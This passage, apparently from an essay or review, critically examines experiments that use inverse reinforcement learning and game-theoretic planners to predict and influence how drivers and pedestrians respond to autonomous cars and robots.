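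In the control condition, the robot car had a reward much like a human driver's, for going fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term for a particular effect on the participant's driving. On a highway, the robot lost reward in proportion to the square of the participant's speed. In another scene, it gained reward when the participant moved to the left, or in some runs to the right. At an intersection, it gained reward when the participant crossed first.

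All the effects appeared. Participants drove more slowly when the robot's reward penalised their speed (F(1,160) = 228.54), moved towards whichever side it favoured (F(2,227) = 55.58), and more often crossed the intersection first (χ²(1,129) = 106.41). An F-value compares the difference between conditions with the scatter within them, and is near 1 when only chance is at work. A chi-squared value above 4 would have been unlikely by chance. The second number in an F-test's brackets reflects how many measurements were treated as independent, but ten people can't provide 160 independent measurements, because each person has their own way of driving. The results are therefore less certain for drivers in general than for these ten, although the intersection analysis did allow for differences between drivers.

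Sadigh also plotted the participants beside a simulated driver who matched the robot's model exactly. The participants moved in the intended direction but didn't match the simulated driver. This may be because they weighed speed and closeness differently from the driver who supplied the weights, or because people don't choose in the way the model assumes, whatever their weights. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

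It is also a lenient test of the inferred weights. Almost anyone brakes when a car merges in front of them, so a planner with a much cruder model, in which people just keep their distance from whatever is ahead, could well have found the same manoeuvre and worked as well. A stricter test would put people in a situation where two plausible rewards predict different responses.

### Finding out who is looking at a phone

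Sadigh tested her probing planner on eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26. She asked them to watch the road in some runs and to play a game on a mobile phone in others. Because she knew when they had been told to play, she could check whether the robot's inference was correct, which is rarely possible when inferring a reward. One version of the robot only updated its belief about the driver as it drove, while the other also used the probing manoeuvres from her simulations.

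On average, the robot gave a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was on the phone. The probing robot was more accurate than the passive one for both kinds of driver. These averages combine the two robots and cover whole encounters, so the probing robot probably did better than 0.66 by the end of a run. Even so, odds of about two to one are weak grounds for pulling out in front of another driver.

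The probes worked because attentive and distracted drivers responded to them differently. When the robot nudged in or braked, attentive drivers kept a larger distance and distracted ones came closer. When it inched into the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let it go first. As in the simulations, the robot backed off if the driver seemed distracted. Attentive and distracted drivers drove much more alike around the passive robot.

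The robot modelled distraction as caring less about collisions. The classification still worked because someone who hasn't seen a car responds to a nudge much like someone who doesn't care about it.

### The same car, twelve times over

Sadigh's planner assumes that a person in a given situation always responds to a given manoeuvre in the same way. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by having people meet the same car repeatedly. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten people took part in person and drove with a wheel and pedals. Each person had 36 encounters, with 12 on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

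The robot car used the same kind of best-response planner as Sadigh's. Its reward increased as the participant slowed down and fell if there was a collision. Participants earned points for making progress and lost points for leaving the road, and they lost 100 points for a collision.

At first people yielded, but they did so less as the encounters went on. The table compares each person's first encounter with their last:

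| Setting | Online: how often people passed (Z) | In person: distance travelled (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | −4.583 | −2.4 |
| Intersection | −3.838 | −3.1 |
| Roundabout | −1.155 | −5.6 |
| All three | −5.798 | −5.952 |

Negative values mean that people passed more often, or got further, in the last encounter. Values below about −2 online, or −2.3 for the ten drivers in a single setting, would be unlikely by chance. Only the change at the online roundabout (p = .248) does not meet this threshold. People had rarely yielded there to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. Among the ten drivers, the roundabout produced the clearest change of the three settings.

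Better driving is an unlikely explanation, because the in-person participants had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores. An inference error is also unlikely, because Sagheb and colleagues didn't infer a reward. They showed participants their score and gave the robot the same scoring rule. Participants may also have wanted to beat the car, and more so over time, but the results can be explained without that.

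A simpler explanation is that people learned what the car would do. A driver surprised by a merging car can do little but brake, while one who has seen it merge eleven times can change lanes first and pass it. Both are trying to score highly, but the planner predicts only the braking. So a robot can have a person's exact reward function and still predict her actions badly, because her best response depends on what she expects the robot to do as well as on what it is doing now.

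In our earlier example, a robot car slowed from 30 to 27 metres per second so that the driver behind would slow to 27.75. With the rewards we used, the robot gains 4.5 points if she follows and loses 4.5 if she goes round it and stays at 30. Slowing down therefore increases the robot's expected reward only while she follows more than half the time, and a robot that plans with a fixed model of her will keep slowing down after she has stopped following.

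Influence may fade more slowly in ordinary traffic. Sagheb and colleagues' car was designed only to avoid collisions and slow the participant down, the kind of adversarial setting that Sadigh had warned her model couldn't handle. A driver who loses a second to a merging car has less reason to work out a way round it.

### Keeping people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy was to make the robot harder to predict. They tried adding noise to its controls, rewarding it for varying its path, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its goals. For the last of these, let b be the person's belief about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision. The robot then maximises

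R_R + λH(b)

where H is entropy, as before, and λ sets how much the person's uncertainty counts. This reverses Sadigh's probing bonus, which rewarded the robot for reducing its own uncertainty about the person. In simulation, it slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the standard planner did. Two of these imitated the in-person participants, one from their first four highway encounters and the other from their last four.

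The researchers then tested both planners on a drone with 11 people. Each participant walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path and tried to get through first. In 25 encounters per person, the drone used the standard planner and always backed off once the person came within a certain distance. In another 25, it used the less predictable planner and switched at random between backing off early and backing off late.

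The standard drone spent more time in reverse than the less predictable one (t(327) = 13.02), so people gave way to it less. But this experiment is weak evidence that the standard drone's influence faded, because the rise in its time in reverse from the first eight encounters to the last eight wasn't significant (t(10) = −1.45). The reported p-value of .09 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .18. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of unpredictability. The less predictable drone sometimes let people come closer before it gave way, and a drone that did so every time might also have reversed less.

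Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, treat the drone's controller as a simplified version of a more general planner. They note that Cooper and colleagues had also found, in 2019, that robots quickly lose their influence in a simple repeated driving game. The new planner models a person's action a_H and how her way of acting changes:

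a_H = π(s, z)

z′ = g(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

Here s is the physical situation and a_R is the robot's action. The variable z is the person's current strategy, such as giving way to merging cars, and z′ is her strategy afterwards. The variable φ describes how she revises her strategy, and it can change too. The robot can't see z or φ, so it keeps probabilities for them and updates these as it watches her. Sadigh's probing planner also kept probabilities for what kind of driver she was, but it assumed that the robot's actions wouldn't change this. With the new model, a car deciding whether to yield to a pedestrian could take into account that yielding may teach her to step out in future.

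To test the new planner, 20 people drove in the simulator with three robot cars. One used the standard best-response planner, another the same planner with random noise, and the third the new planner. Each person encountered each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. At first, all three cars could slow people down or make them yield. By the end, participants had learned to counter the standard and noisy cars, but the car with the new planner still slowed them on the highway and crossed the intersection first.

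Over all encounters, participants made less progress with the new planner than with either of the others, on the highway (F(1,599) = 97.7) and at the intersection (F(1,599) = 25.9). These tests treat 600 encounters as independent although they came from 20 people, so they probably overstate the certainty. The new planner had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car (p = .87).

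Participants also rated the new planner's car as harder to predict than the others and felt they had to change their own driving more. Adding noise hadn't been enough to preserve a car's influence on people, which suggests that the influence lasts because the car adapts to what they have learned, not just because it behaves erratically.

The experiments measured success by how well the robot performed, but behavior that helps the robot may be bad for the people around it. The drone kept its right of way by leaving people unsure whether its objective included avoiding them. A car that did this at a crossing would be using a version of the credible threat described earlier. The tactic would work by making it harder for pedestrians to predict the movements of a car that could kill them.

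### Crossings for chocolate and in virtual reality

The experiments so far concern how people respond to a robot, and in most of them the researchers treated the person's reward as known. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) had people play sequential Chicken as a board game to measure how they weigh time against a collision. Sixteen people aged 22 to 48 played in pairs at a table. Each player started ten squares from the crossing point, and both chose their moves with cards they revealed at the same time.

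Each pair played three games in which they had to avoid a collision and cross as quickly as possible, as if on their way to work. They then played three games for chocolate. The first player across received two chocolates and the other received one, but neither received any if they collided.

The fitted weights suggested that players cared more about time than about collisions. In the chocolate games, the best-fitting penalties were around 0 for a collision and 30 for each turn of delay. The games without chocolate showed the same preference, but more weakly. Camara and colleagues were surprised, because a real crash usually costs millions of times as much as a second of commuting. They suggest that the board game made people think about winning and losing.

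We can check this explanation because we know the rewards in the chocolate games. A player who holds back can normally expect one chocolate. A player who presses on gets two, or none if there is a collision, so pressing on is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is below a half. Bold players were therefore playing sensibly. But they were rewarded for being first, not for being quick. The fitted model had penalties for delay and collisions but no term for winning, so it could represent a wish to win only as impatience. A car that used these weights on a street would predict that the same people would risk their lives to save a few seconds.

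In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, Merat, Camara and colleagues (2024) moved the measurement to virtual reality. Participants crossed in front of a simulated car whose game-theoretic controller adapted to how they crossed. They valued avoiding a collision about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, which reversed the earlier result.

Taken literally, however, that makes a collision only as bad as losing 0.16 seconds. Soni and Fox's controller sets the penalty for a conflict at 100 seconds, which is 625 times as much. A pedestrian with the virtual-reality weights would rather be hit than wait for a fifth of a second. The weights may describe how people behaved in front of a car that couldn't hurt them, but they can't be what the same people want on a street. Moving from a table to a virtual road reversed which penalty was larger, so moving to a real road could easily change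 the ratio again.

In *Modelling the Behaviour of Automated Vehicles when Interacting with Pedestrians in Jaywalking*, Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis applied maximum entropy IRL to virtual-reality crossings recorded in Karlsruhe. A participant in a headset tried to cross at an unmarked place while a simulated vehicle approached from the left. They inferred the automated car's reward, not the pedestrian's, and treated the pedestrian as an external object. They sorted situations into seven ranges of time to collision, from under half a second to over four seconds, and gave the car five possible actions, from harsh braking to harsh acceleration. The inferred reward was higher when there was more time to collision, as one would expect of a car designed to avoid pedestrians. They have not yet compared trajectories generated from this reward with the recorded ones.

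The same method could infer the pedestrian's reward from her side of the recordings, but time to collision alone probably wouldn't capture what she responds to. A time to collision of three seconds means a distance of 7 metres at about 8 km/h, the average speed in these recordings, and 42 metres at 50 km/h. Orfanou and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Petzoldt in which the critical gap, where people switch from waiting to crossing, was 3.5 seconds for a car at 30 km/h and slightly less than 3 seconds at 50 km/h. People accepted less time in front of the faster car, although it would hurt them more, probably because they judge partly by distance and the gap at 50 km/h was still about 10 metres longer. An analyst who assumed that they judged the cars correctly might instead conclude that they mind fast cars less.

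Distance may also explain an apparent distrust of driverless cars. In a 2017 experiment by Palmeiro and colleagues, which Orfanou and colleagues also cite, the critical gap was about 5.5 seconds for a conventional vehicle and 7 seconds for an automated one, but the critical speeds were about 16 km/h and 12 km/h respectively. At those speeds, the gaps equal about 24 metres for the conventional vehicle and 23 metres for the automated one. If people were judging by distance, they treated the two vehicles almost identically.

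All these crossings involve one pedestrian and one vehicle. In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used virtual reality to study several pedestrians and driverless vehicles sharing a space, where people can also respond to each other.

### A robot that announces who goes first

Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, used IRL to predict how people would walk around a small wheeled robot in real space. They fitted the maximum entropy method to recordings of four people, each of whom made 64 walks with a robot that gave way and 64 with a robot that ignored them. The researchers told people beforehand which robot they were facing, which avoids confusing people's preferences with their beliefs about the robot.

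The result was one reward function for people who think the robot will give way and another for people who think it won't. To predict someone who hasn't been told whether it will give way, the robot estimates what she believes from the signals and movements she has seen, then weights the two predictions by that estimate. Its planner can change the robot's speed and direction and can send a signal to a vibrating device the person wears. One long vibration means the robot will go first, and three short ones mean the person should. In simulation, the planner used the signal only when it was unclear who would reach the crossing point first.

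Twelve other people then crossed paths with the robot in a room measuring 8 by 10 metres, while doing arithmetic to keep their minds off it. They met a robot that used both signals and motion, a robot that used motion alone, and a robot that avoided collisions without predicting people at all. In some trials the planner gave more weight to the person's progress, and in others to the robot's. These were the averages:

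| | Signals and motion | Motion alone | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes in front, person has priority | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person passes in front, robot has priority | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Length of walk, person has priority | 6.42 m | 6.62 m | 6.79 m |
| Length of walk, robot has priority | 6.64 m | 6.68 m | 6.91 m |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 6.58 | 4.58 | 3.33 |

People who understand the robot should pass in front of it when they have priority and behind it when they don't. When people had priority, planning the robot's motion with the inferred rewards more than doubled how often they went in front. When the robot had priority, motion alone helped very little, and people still walked in front of it half the time. The likely reason is that people can see a robot slow down to give way, but when it keeps going, they need the vibration to know that it won't slow down later.

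Che and colleagues' robot announced its plan and got to go first in 89 per cent of the trials where it had priority, whereas Sagheb and colleagues' drone kept its right of way by obscuring its goals. The announcing robot had an easier task, because its planner assumed that people would cooperate and the participants had no obvious reason to compete with it. They had also learned the signals in advance, and the researchers told them the robot's true intention after each of the first ten trials with each type of robot. A pedestrian who is late for work may ignore a car's announcement that it is going first, especially if she has seen such cars stop anyway. In Che and colleagues' model, a robot's movements can also undermine its announcement. When a simulated robot announced that it would go first but then slowed down, the person's predicted belief shifted back towards the robot giving way.

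### Harmless crashes and short acquaintances

In a simulator, researchers can safely record the same people driving among cars that behave differently, which can reduce the ambiguity in an inferred reward. Sagheb and colleagues showed that this design is practical by having 20 drivers each meet three kinds of car. The researchers took the reward from the scoring rule instead of inferring it, but another analyst could infer a reward from the encounters with one kind of car, use it to predict the encounters with another, and compare it with the points the drivers earned. That would be a much harder test of IRL than making a driver brake by pulling in front of them.

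The same safety makes the fear of a real crash almost impossible to measure. Participants who collided lost 100 points in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator and a chocolate or two in Camara and colleagues' game. Higher stakes would make people more careful, but not afraid for their lives. Laboratory studies are therefore better at showing which way people's behaviour changes, or how quickly they learn, than at estimating how large a penalty for conflict a car should assume on a real road.

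Another limitation is that the participants were mostly young adults at universities, and the oldest of Camara and colleagues' players was 48. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how a child, or someone who needs twice as long to cross, would behave. The experiments were also short. Drivers started working round a predictable car within a dozen encounters, but a commuter may meet thousands of driverless cars over several years, and a simulator session cannot show how that commuter would eventually behave.

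These experiments are also too small to measure how often rare events such as collisions happen. The largest, the 2025 driving study, had 3,600 encounters. Even if none of them had ended in a collision, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 1,200, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a car that had 1,000 encounters a day would average almost one collision a day.

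## What recorded traffic, crowds and road driving show

People recorded on real roads could have been hurt, so they had a reason to be careful that participants in a simulator lack. But researchers cannot control how the cars behave, and they have no scoring rule to compare an inferred reward with. They therefore judge IRL methods by fitting rewards to some of the recordings, using those rewards to predict movement in the rest, and measuring how far the predicted positions are from the real ones.

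Many studies of drivers use NGSIM, a public collection of recordings from two Californian highways, US-101 and I-80. Cameras on nearby buildings filmed the traffic, all of it driven by humans, in 2005. The data give each vehicle's position ten times a second.

### Drivers who make room for others

A driver who slows down to let another car merge gives up some time for a stranger. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, explain this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. They express it as an angle φ:

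g₁ = cos(φ) r₁ + sin(φ) r₂

Here r₁ is the driver's own reward, r₂ is the other driver's, and g₁ is what the driver tries to maximise. At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants to do better than the other. Between 0° and 90° the angle serves the same purpose as Bansal and colleagues' selfishness factor, which can't represent competitive drivers.

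Schwarting and colleagues first learned the rewards from NGSIM with the maximum entropy method. They then treated traffic as a game in which each driver maximises g, and computed a Nash equilibrium. Unlike Sadigh's planner, this game has no leader. Every candidate angle leads to a different predicted path. The likelihood of an angle depends on the distance d between that path and the real one, roughly as

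exp(−d²/2σ²)

where σ sets how much error to tolerate. For example, with σ at 2 metres, suppose that an angle of 0° puts the driver 4 metres from where they really went, and 45° puts them 1 metre away. Then 45° is 6.5 times as likely. The car keeps updating the angle as it watches.

The researchers tested this on 92 merges on US-101. In their baseline, each driver plans well but assumes that everyone else will simply stay in lane. The errors below are relative to that baseline:

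| Model | Mean squared error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no interaction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Game with the best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 | 0.906 |
| Game with the angle updated during the merge | 0.753 | 0.868 |

Schwarting and colleagues report the last row as a 25 per cent cut in error. They squared the errors, so I took square roots to get the distances in the right-hand column, where the cut is about 13 per cent. The game with selfish drivers is only slightly better than the baseline, so most of the gain comes from the angle. They also applied the method to left turns across oncoming traffic, but only in simulation. The car waited for two selfish drivers to pass and turned in front of an altruistic one.

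The angle may not measure a lasting attitude to other people. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the main lane starts out selfish, becomes more prosocial about three seconds later while dropping back, and turns selfish again once the other car has merged. Merging drivers also scored as more competitive than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). But the drivers in the lane had once merged too, so a simpler explanation is that merging drivers have more to lose by waiting because their lane is about to end.

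The crossing shows how the two can be confused. Suppose the car would lose 2 points by stopping and the pedestrian would lose c points by waiting. She waits if 2 sin(φ) is greater than c cos(φ), or

tan(φ) > c/2

If c is 2, the pedestrian waits only if her angle is above 45°, but if she is in no hurry and c is 1, she waits at any angle above 27°. An analyst who assumes that everyone loses 2 points by waiting will mistake a patient pedestrian for a considerate one. If the car is already moving slowly and would lose only 1 point by stopping, a considerate pedestrian at 70° who loses 2 points by waiting still waits, while a patient one at 30° who loses 1 point goes.

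A self-driving car also has little time to estimate another driver's angle. In a simulated merge where the true angle was 80°, the estimate was unreliable until the two cars began to affect each other. At a crossing, that interaction may begin only a few seconds before the self-driving car has to commit to an action.

### The angle as an input to a neural network

Newer predictors combine the angle with a neural network. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate the angle from three seconds of a vehicle's movement, then passes it to a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a plausible path. The network also receives the car's own planned path, so it is a conditional predictor.

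On NGSIM, the closest of the network's predicted paths was off by an average of 0.28 metres over the next five seconds, compared with 0.35 for the best competing network. A planner can't identify the closest path in advance, however, and by another measure that doesn't depend on picking it, the error after five seconds was 2.85 metres. Giving every driver a fixed angle of 45° instead of estimating it raised the closest path's average error by 3 centimetres, and leaving out the car's plan raised it by 4. The benefit of including the plan may be overstated, because the obvious substitute for a plan in recorded traffic is the path the car went on to take, which may already reflect what its neighbour did.

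In one merge on I-80, the estimated angle of a slow-moving car rose from about 0° to 135° within seconds. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as strong altruism. But the cosine of 135° is negative, so according to the formula this driver wanted to be worse off. The driver may just have been stuck in slow traffic. The network can still use the angle, because it learns from the data what drivers with each value tend to do next. Its accuracy shows that the angle helps predict what drivers will do in the near future, which it could do without measuring anyone's preferences.

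### Courtesy and the other weights

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* defines consideration by the inconvenience that a driver causes:

courtesy cost = max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the other person's cost given what the driver does, and C_alt is what that cost would have been in an alternative situation. The driver gets no credit for making the other person better off than in the alternative, so the choice of alternative matters. If our pedestrian loses 2 points by waiting, a car that goes first leaves her 2 points worse off than an empty road would. It leaves her no worse off than a car that just keeps its speed, because she would have had to wait for that car too. In a simulation with a human driver turning right, changing the alternative in this way changed who went first.

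To find out whether people drive courteously, the researchers fitted two reward functions to 100 lane changes on I-80, one with a courtesy term and one without. They then used both to plan another 53 lane changes. With the courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to those the drivers had taken. But adding it also changed the other weights:

| What the driver cares about | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
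|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target lane | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping to the desired speed | 20,800 | 196 |
| Avoiding jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering smoothly | 391 | 236 |
| Distance from other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | – | 98,900 |

The weight on speed fell by a factor of about 100 and the weight on jerk rose by a similar factor, so the trade-off between them changed about 12,000-fold. Both columns describe the same people making the same lane changes, so at most one can be right about how they weigh speed against comfort. Without the courtesy term, a driver who keeps up speed to avoid delaying the car behind may look like someone who values speed for its own sake. If so, adding the next missing feature could change the weights again. The better fit supports including courtesy in a predictor but gives little reason to trust the new weights.

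### Calm and aggressive drivers in the same recordings

The lane-change study fitted one set of weights to everybody. In our earlier lane-keeping example, a driver who is typically 0.2 metres off centre has a weight of 25, and one who is typically 0.5 metres off has a weight of 4. If we fit a single weight to equal amounts of data from both, we get 6.9. This predicts that each driver will typically be 0.38 metres off, which is almost twice the first driver's actual figure and about three-quarters of the second's.

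*Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) compared a separate reward for each driver with one shared reward, using 100 vehicles recorded on US-101. The method generates possible five-second paths with different speeds and lanes, and fits the reward weights by maximum entropy. The researchers took the model's three most probable paths and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's real position. The average distance was 1.75 metres with separate rewards, 2.31 metres with a shared reward, and 3.60 metres with standard hand-written rules for following other cars and changing lanes.

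The advantage of separate rewards is probably smaller than this. Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second clips from each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, so the clips must overlap. In a further test, they fitted each driver's reward to 30 clips and tested it on the other 20, with an error of 1.82 metres. Many of those test clips must have shared moments with the training clips. The shared reward had an error of 2.33 metres, but it was tested on drivers whose data hadn't been used to fit it. Some of the difference may therefore come from fitting and testing on the same traffic, rather than from fitting to the individual driver. A car that meets a stranger also doesn't have a minute of their driving to learn from.

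The study also tested whether it matters how the surrounding cars respond. In one version, those cars repeated their recorded movements whatever the driver did. In the other, they braked according to a standard formula if the driver cut in. Replaying the recordings gave a better fit to the training clips but a slightly larger error on the test clips, 1.88 metres instead of 1.82. This is probably because some of the driver's options seem to end in a crash if the other cars can't brake, so the model wrongly treats them as options the driver would never consider. Removing a feature similar to courtesy, which measures how much speed other drivers lose, raised the error to 1.90 metres. Both effects are in the expected direction but small.

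A car that learns a single reward from drivers with different styles can perform worse than those drivers do on average. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, trained a car on equal numbers of demonstrations from selfish, prosocial and altruistic simulated drivers at an intersection. The car got through 24 per cent of the time, crashed 18 per cent of the time and otherwise ran out of time. The selfish drivers had got through 70 per cent of the time and the prosocial ones 54 per cent, so the average for the three groups was at least 41 per cent, even if the altruistic drivers never got through. On a simpler grid, the car trained on the mixture always stopped before the intersection and never crossed.

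Koev's remedy is to let the designer choose a target angle and penalise rewards that depart from it. On the grid, the same mixed data then produced a car that rushed through, gave way selectively or never crossed, depending on the target. This is useful for a car that will drive by the learned reward, but it doesn't help a car predict strangers, because the designer can't choose their angles. To predict them, the car needs something like Sadigh's belief over several types of driver.

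### Pedestrians and crowds

Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, give each person in a crowd separate weights for reaching their goal, keeping away from others and saving effort. Their algorithm adjusts one person's weights, recomputes how everyone would move in the resulting game, and goes on to the next person until the predicted features match the recorded ones. They tested it on Speedway, their own recordings of a busy intersection on a university campus:

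| Method | Average error | Error at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| One reward shared by everyone | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| Best neural network without rewards | 0.29 m | 0.69 m |
| A separate reward for each person | 0.26 m | 0.60 m |

The shared reward had the largest average error of the nine methods tested on these recordings. Separate rewards cut this error by 35 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement on Speedway as more than twofold. On five older datasets with sparser crowds, the same neural network was slightly more accurate than separate rewards, with an average error of 0.19 metres compared with about 0.22.

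Speedway is a smaller test than it seems, because Chandra and colleagues built its 500 groups of three pedestrians from only 20 recorded walks, five in each of four directions. Each set of three directions gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 groups. Unless all 20 people were there at once, many of these groups combine people who never met and so can't have reacted to each other. The same walks would also appear in both the training and test groups. The method with a shared reward also leaves out the game between pedestrians, so the comparison changes two things at once. The results are consistent with people in a crowd wanting different things, but we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that.

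For pedestrians and cars, the closest match to our crossing is *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024), which covers Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It uses multi-agent adversarial IRL to model how cars and pedestrians swerve, speed up or slow down to avoid each other, and compares the simulated movements with real ones. Interactions were most competitive in Las Vegas and least in Singapore, and less competitive where road users yielded to pedestrians. A 2023 study by Nasernejad, Sayed and Alsaleh had already used the same family of methods to model conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles.

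A car that used a reward fitted in Las Vegas might therefore predict pedestrians in Singapore badly. But people in the two cities may have the same preferences and just expect different things of local drivers, or cross different kinds of road. It is also unclear how much the study reveals about driverless cars. Its four cities are the same as those in nuPlan, a public dataset of human driving that it cites. If its recordings came from there, people were driving the cars it calls "autonomous vehicles".

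### What driverless cars use

Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, examined 641 papers on how driverless cars plan their movements. Usually, one part of the software predicts where other road users will go, and another part uses these predictions to plan a path. Hu and colleagues report that AI is already widely used for prediction and that many of these systems are commercially mature. Learned planners are less established, and developers often limit them to high-level decisions, with conventional software underneath as a safeguard.

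The predictor in this design could use an inferred reward function, but a network trained on recorded paths fits the design equally well. If the predictor's output doesn't depend on the car's plan, the design has the same weakness as the moving-obstacle planners we started with, however accurate the predictions are. A survey of research papers can't establish which kind of predictor a particular company uses on the road, and companies may use methods they haven't published.

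IRL has also been used in real cars to set the car's own goals. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the car's reward was learned from human drivers. The success of such a car shows that IRL can produce acceptable driving, but not that the car can infer what a pedestrian wants.

Unlike NGSIM, the recordings made by companies that run driverless cars show how people respond to those cars. A network can learn these responses, but not how people would respond to manoeuvres that the company's cars never try.

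### Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

Drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator learned to get past a predictable car. The evidence that people take advantage of cautious cars on real roads is weaker. Hu and colleagues write that pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers often impede driverless cars at intersections, but they give no measurements. People get in the way of human drivers too, so a count of blocked driverless cars would need to be compared with how often human drivers are blocked.

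Schwarting and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of Californian crashes involving driverless cars. In 57 per cent of them, a human driver had hit the driverless car from behind, in many cases because it did something the driver didn't expect. This is evidence that cautious cars can be hard to predict, but not that other drivers gain from their caution.

Manufacturers have long worried about exploitation. According to a 2016 Guardian article, which *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* cites, Volvo intended to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't bully them. The plan suggests an experiment in which a company runs identical cars on the same streets, some clearly marked as driverless and some not, and counts how often people step out in front of each. Any difference would reflect what people believe about driverless cars. If the difference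 grew over several months, people would probably be learning.

Without such a comparison, observers can easily mistake ordinary crossing for exploitation. A car that brakes early gives pedestrians more chances to cross safely, and someone who steps out after it slows is taking one of those chances. Soni and Fox's view that people learn to push in front of cars that always yield is plausible, but these observations don't establish it.

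### Good predictions from a wrong reward

A reward function that predicts recorded traffic well can still be wrong about the situations a planner cares about most, because dangerous situations are rare in the recordings. We began with two pedestrians who would each lose 5 seconds by waiting, one of whom minded a conflict ten times as much as the other. Suppose that both are noisily rational and that each second has a weight of 0.635, as before. If stepping out carries a probability p of conflict, and a conflict is as bad as losing C seconds, the log-odds of stepping out are

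0.635 × (5 − pC)

The table shows how often each of them steps out:

| Risk of conflict | C = 100 seconds | C = 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 92.7% | 4.0% |

Telling these two people apart at the safer gap would take about 30,000 recorded crossings, even if the model were otherwise exactly right. A small flaw in the model could easily hide the difference. If only one gap in a thousand is as risky as the one in the second row, the two rewards will also get almost the same average score on new recordings from the same street. But a car that relies on a pedestrian waiting at the risky gap needs the correct reward.

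In some methods, the researchers set the penalty for a crash instead of inferring it from how people drive. Huang and colleagues rule out any path that would lead to a collision before they fit the weights, which is sensible for predicting ordinary traffic, where drivers almost never choose such paths.

The usual way of choosing test data also hides the problem of changed transition dynamics. The NGSIM studies train and test on the same highways, among the same kinds of human driver, so a reward that would fail around driverless cars can still score well. With recordings that include both human drivers and driverless cars, researchers could run the harder test suggested earlier for simulators, fitting a reward to encounters with one kind of car and using it to predict encounters with the other. They could also fit a reward to behavior at wide gaps and use it to predict behavior at narrow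 ones. In either test, they could train a neural network on the same data for comparison. If the reward predicted the new encounters better than the network did, that would be much stronger evidence that it had captured something about what people want.
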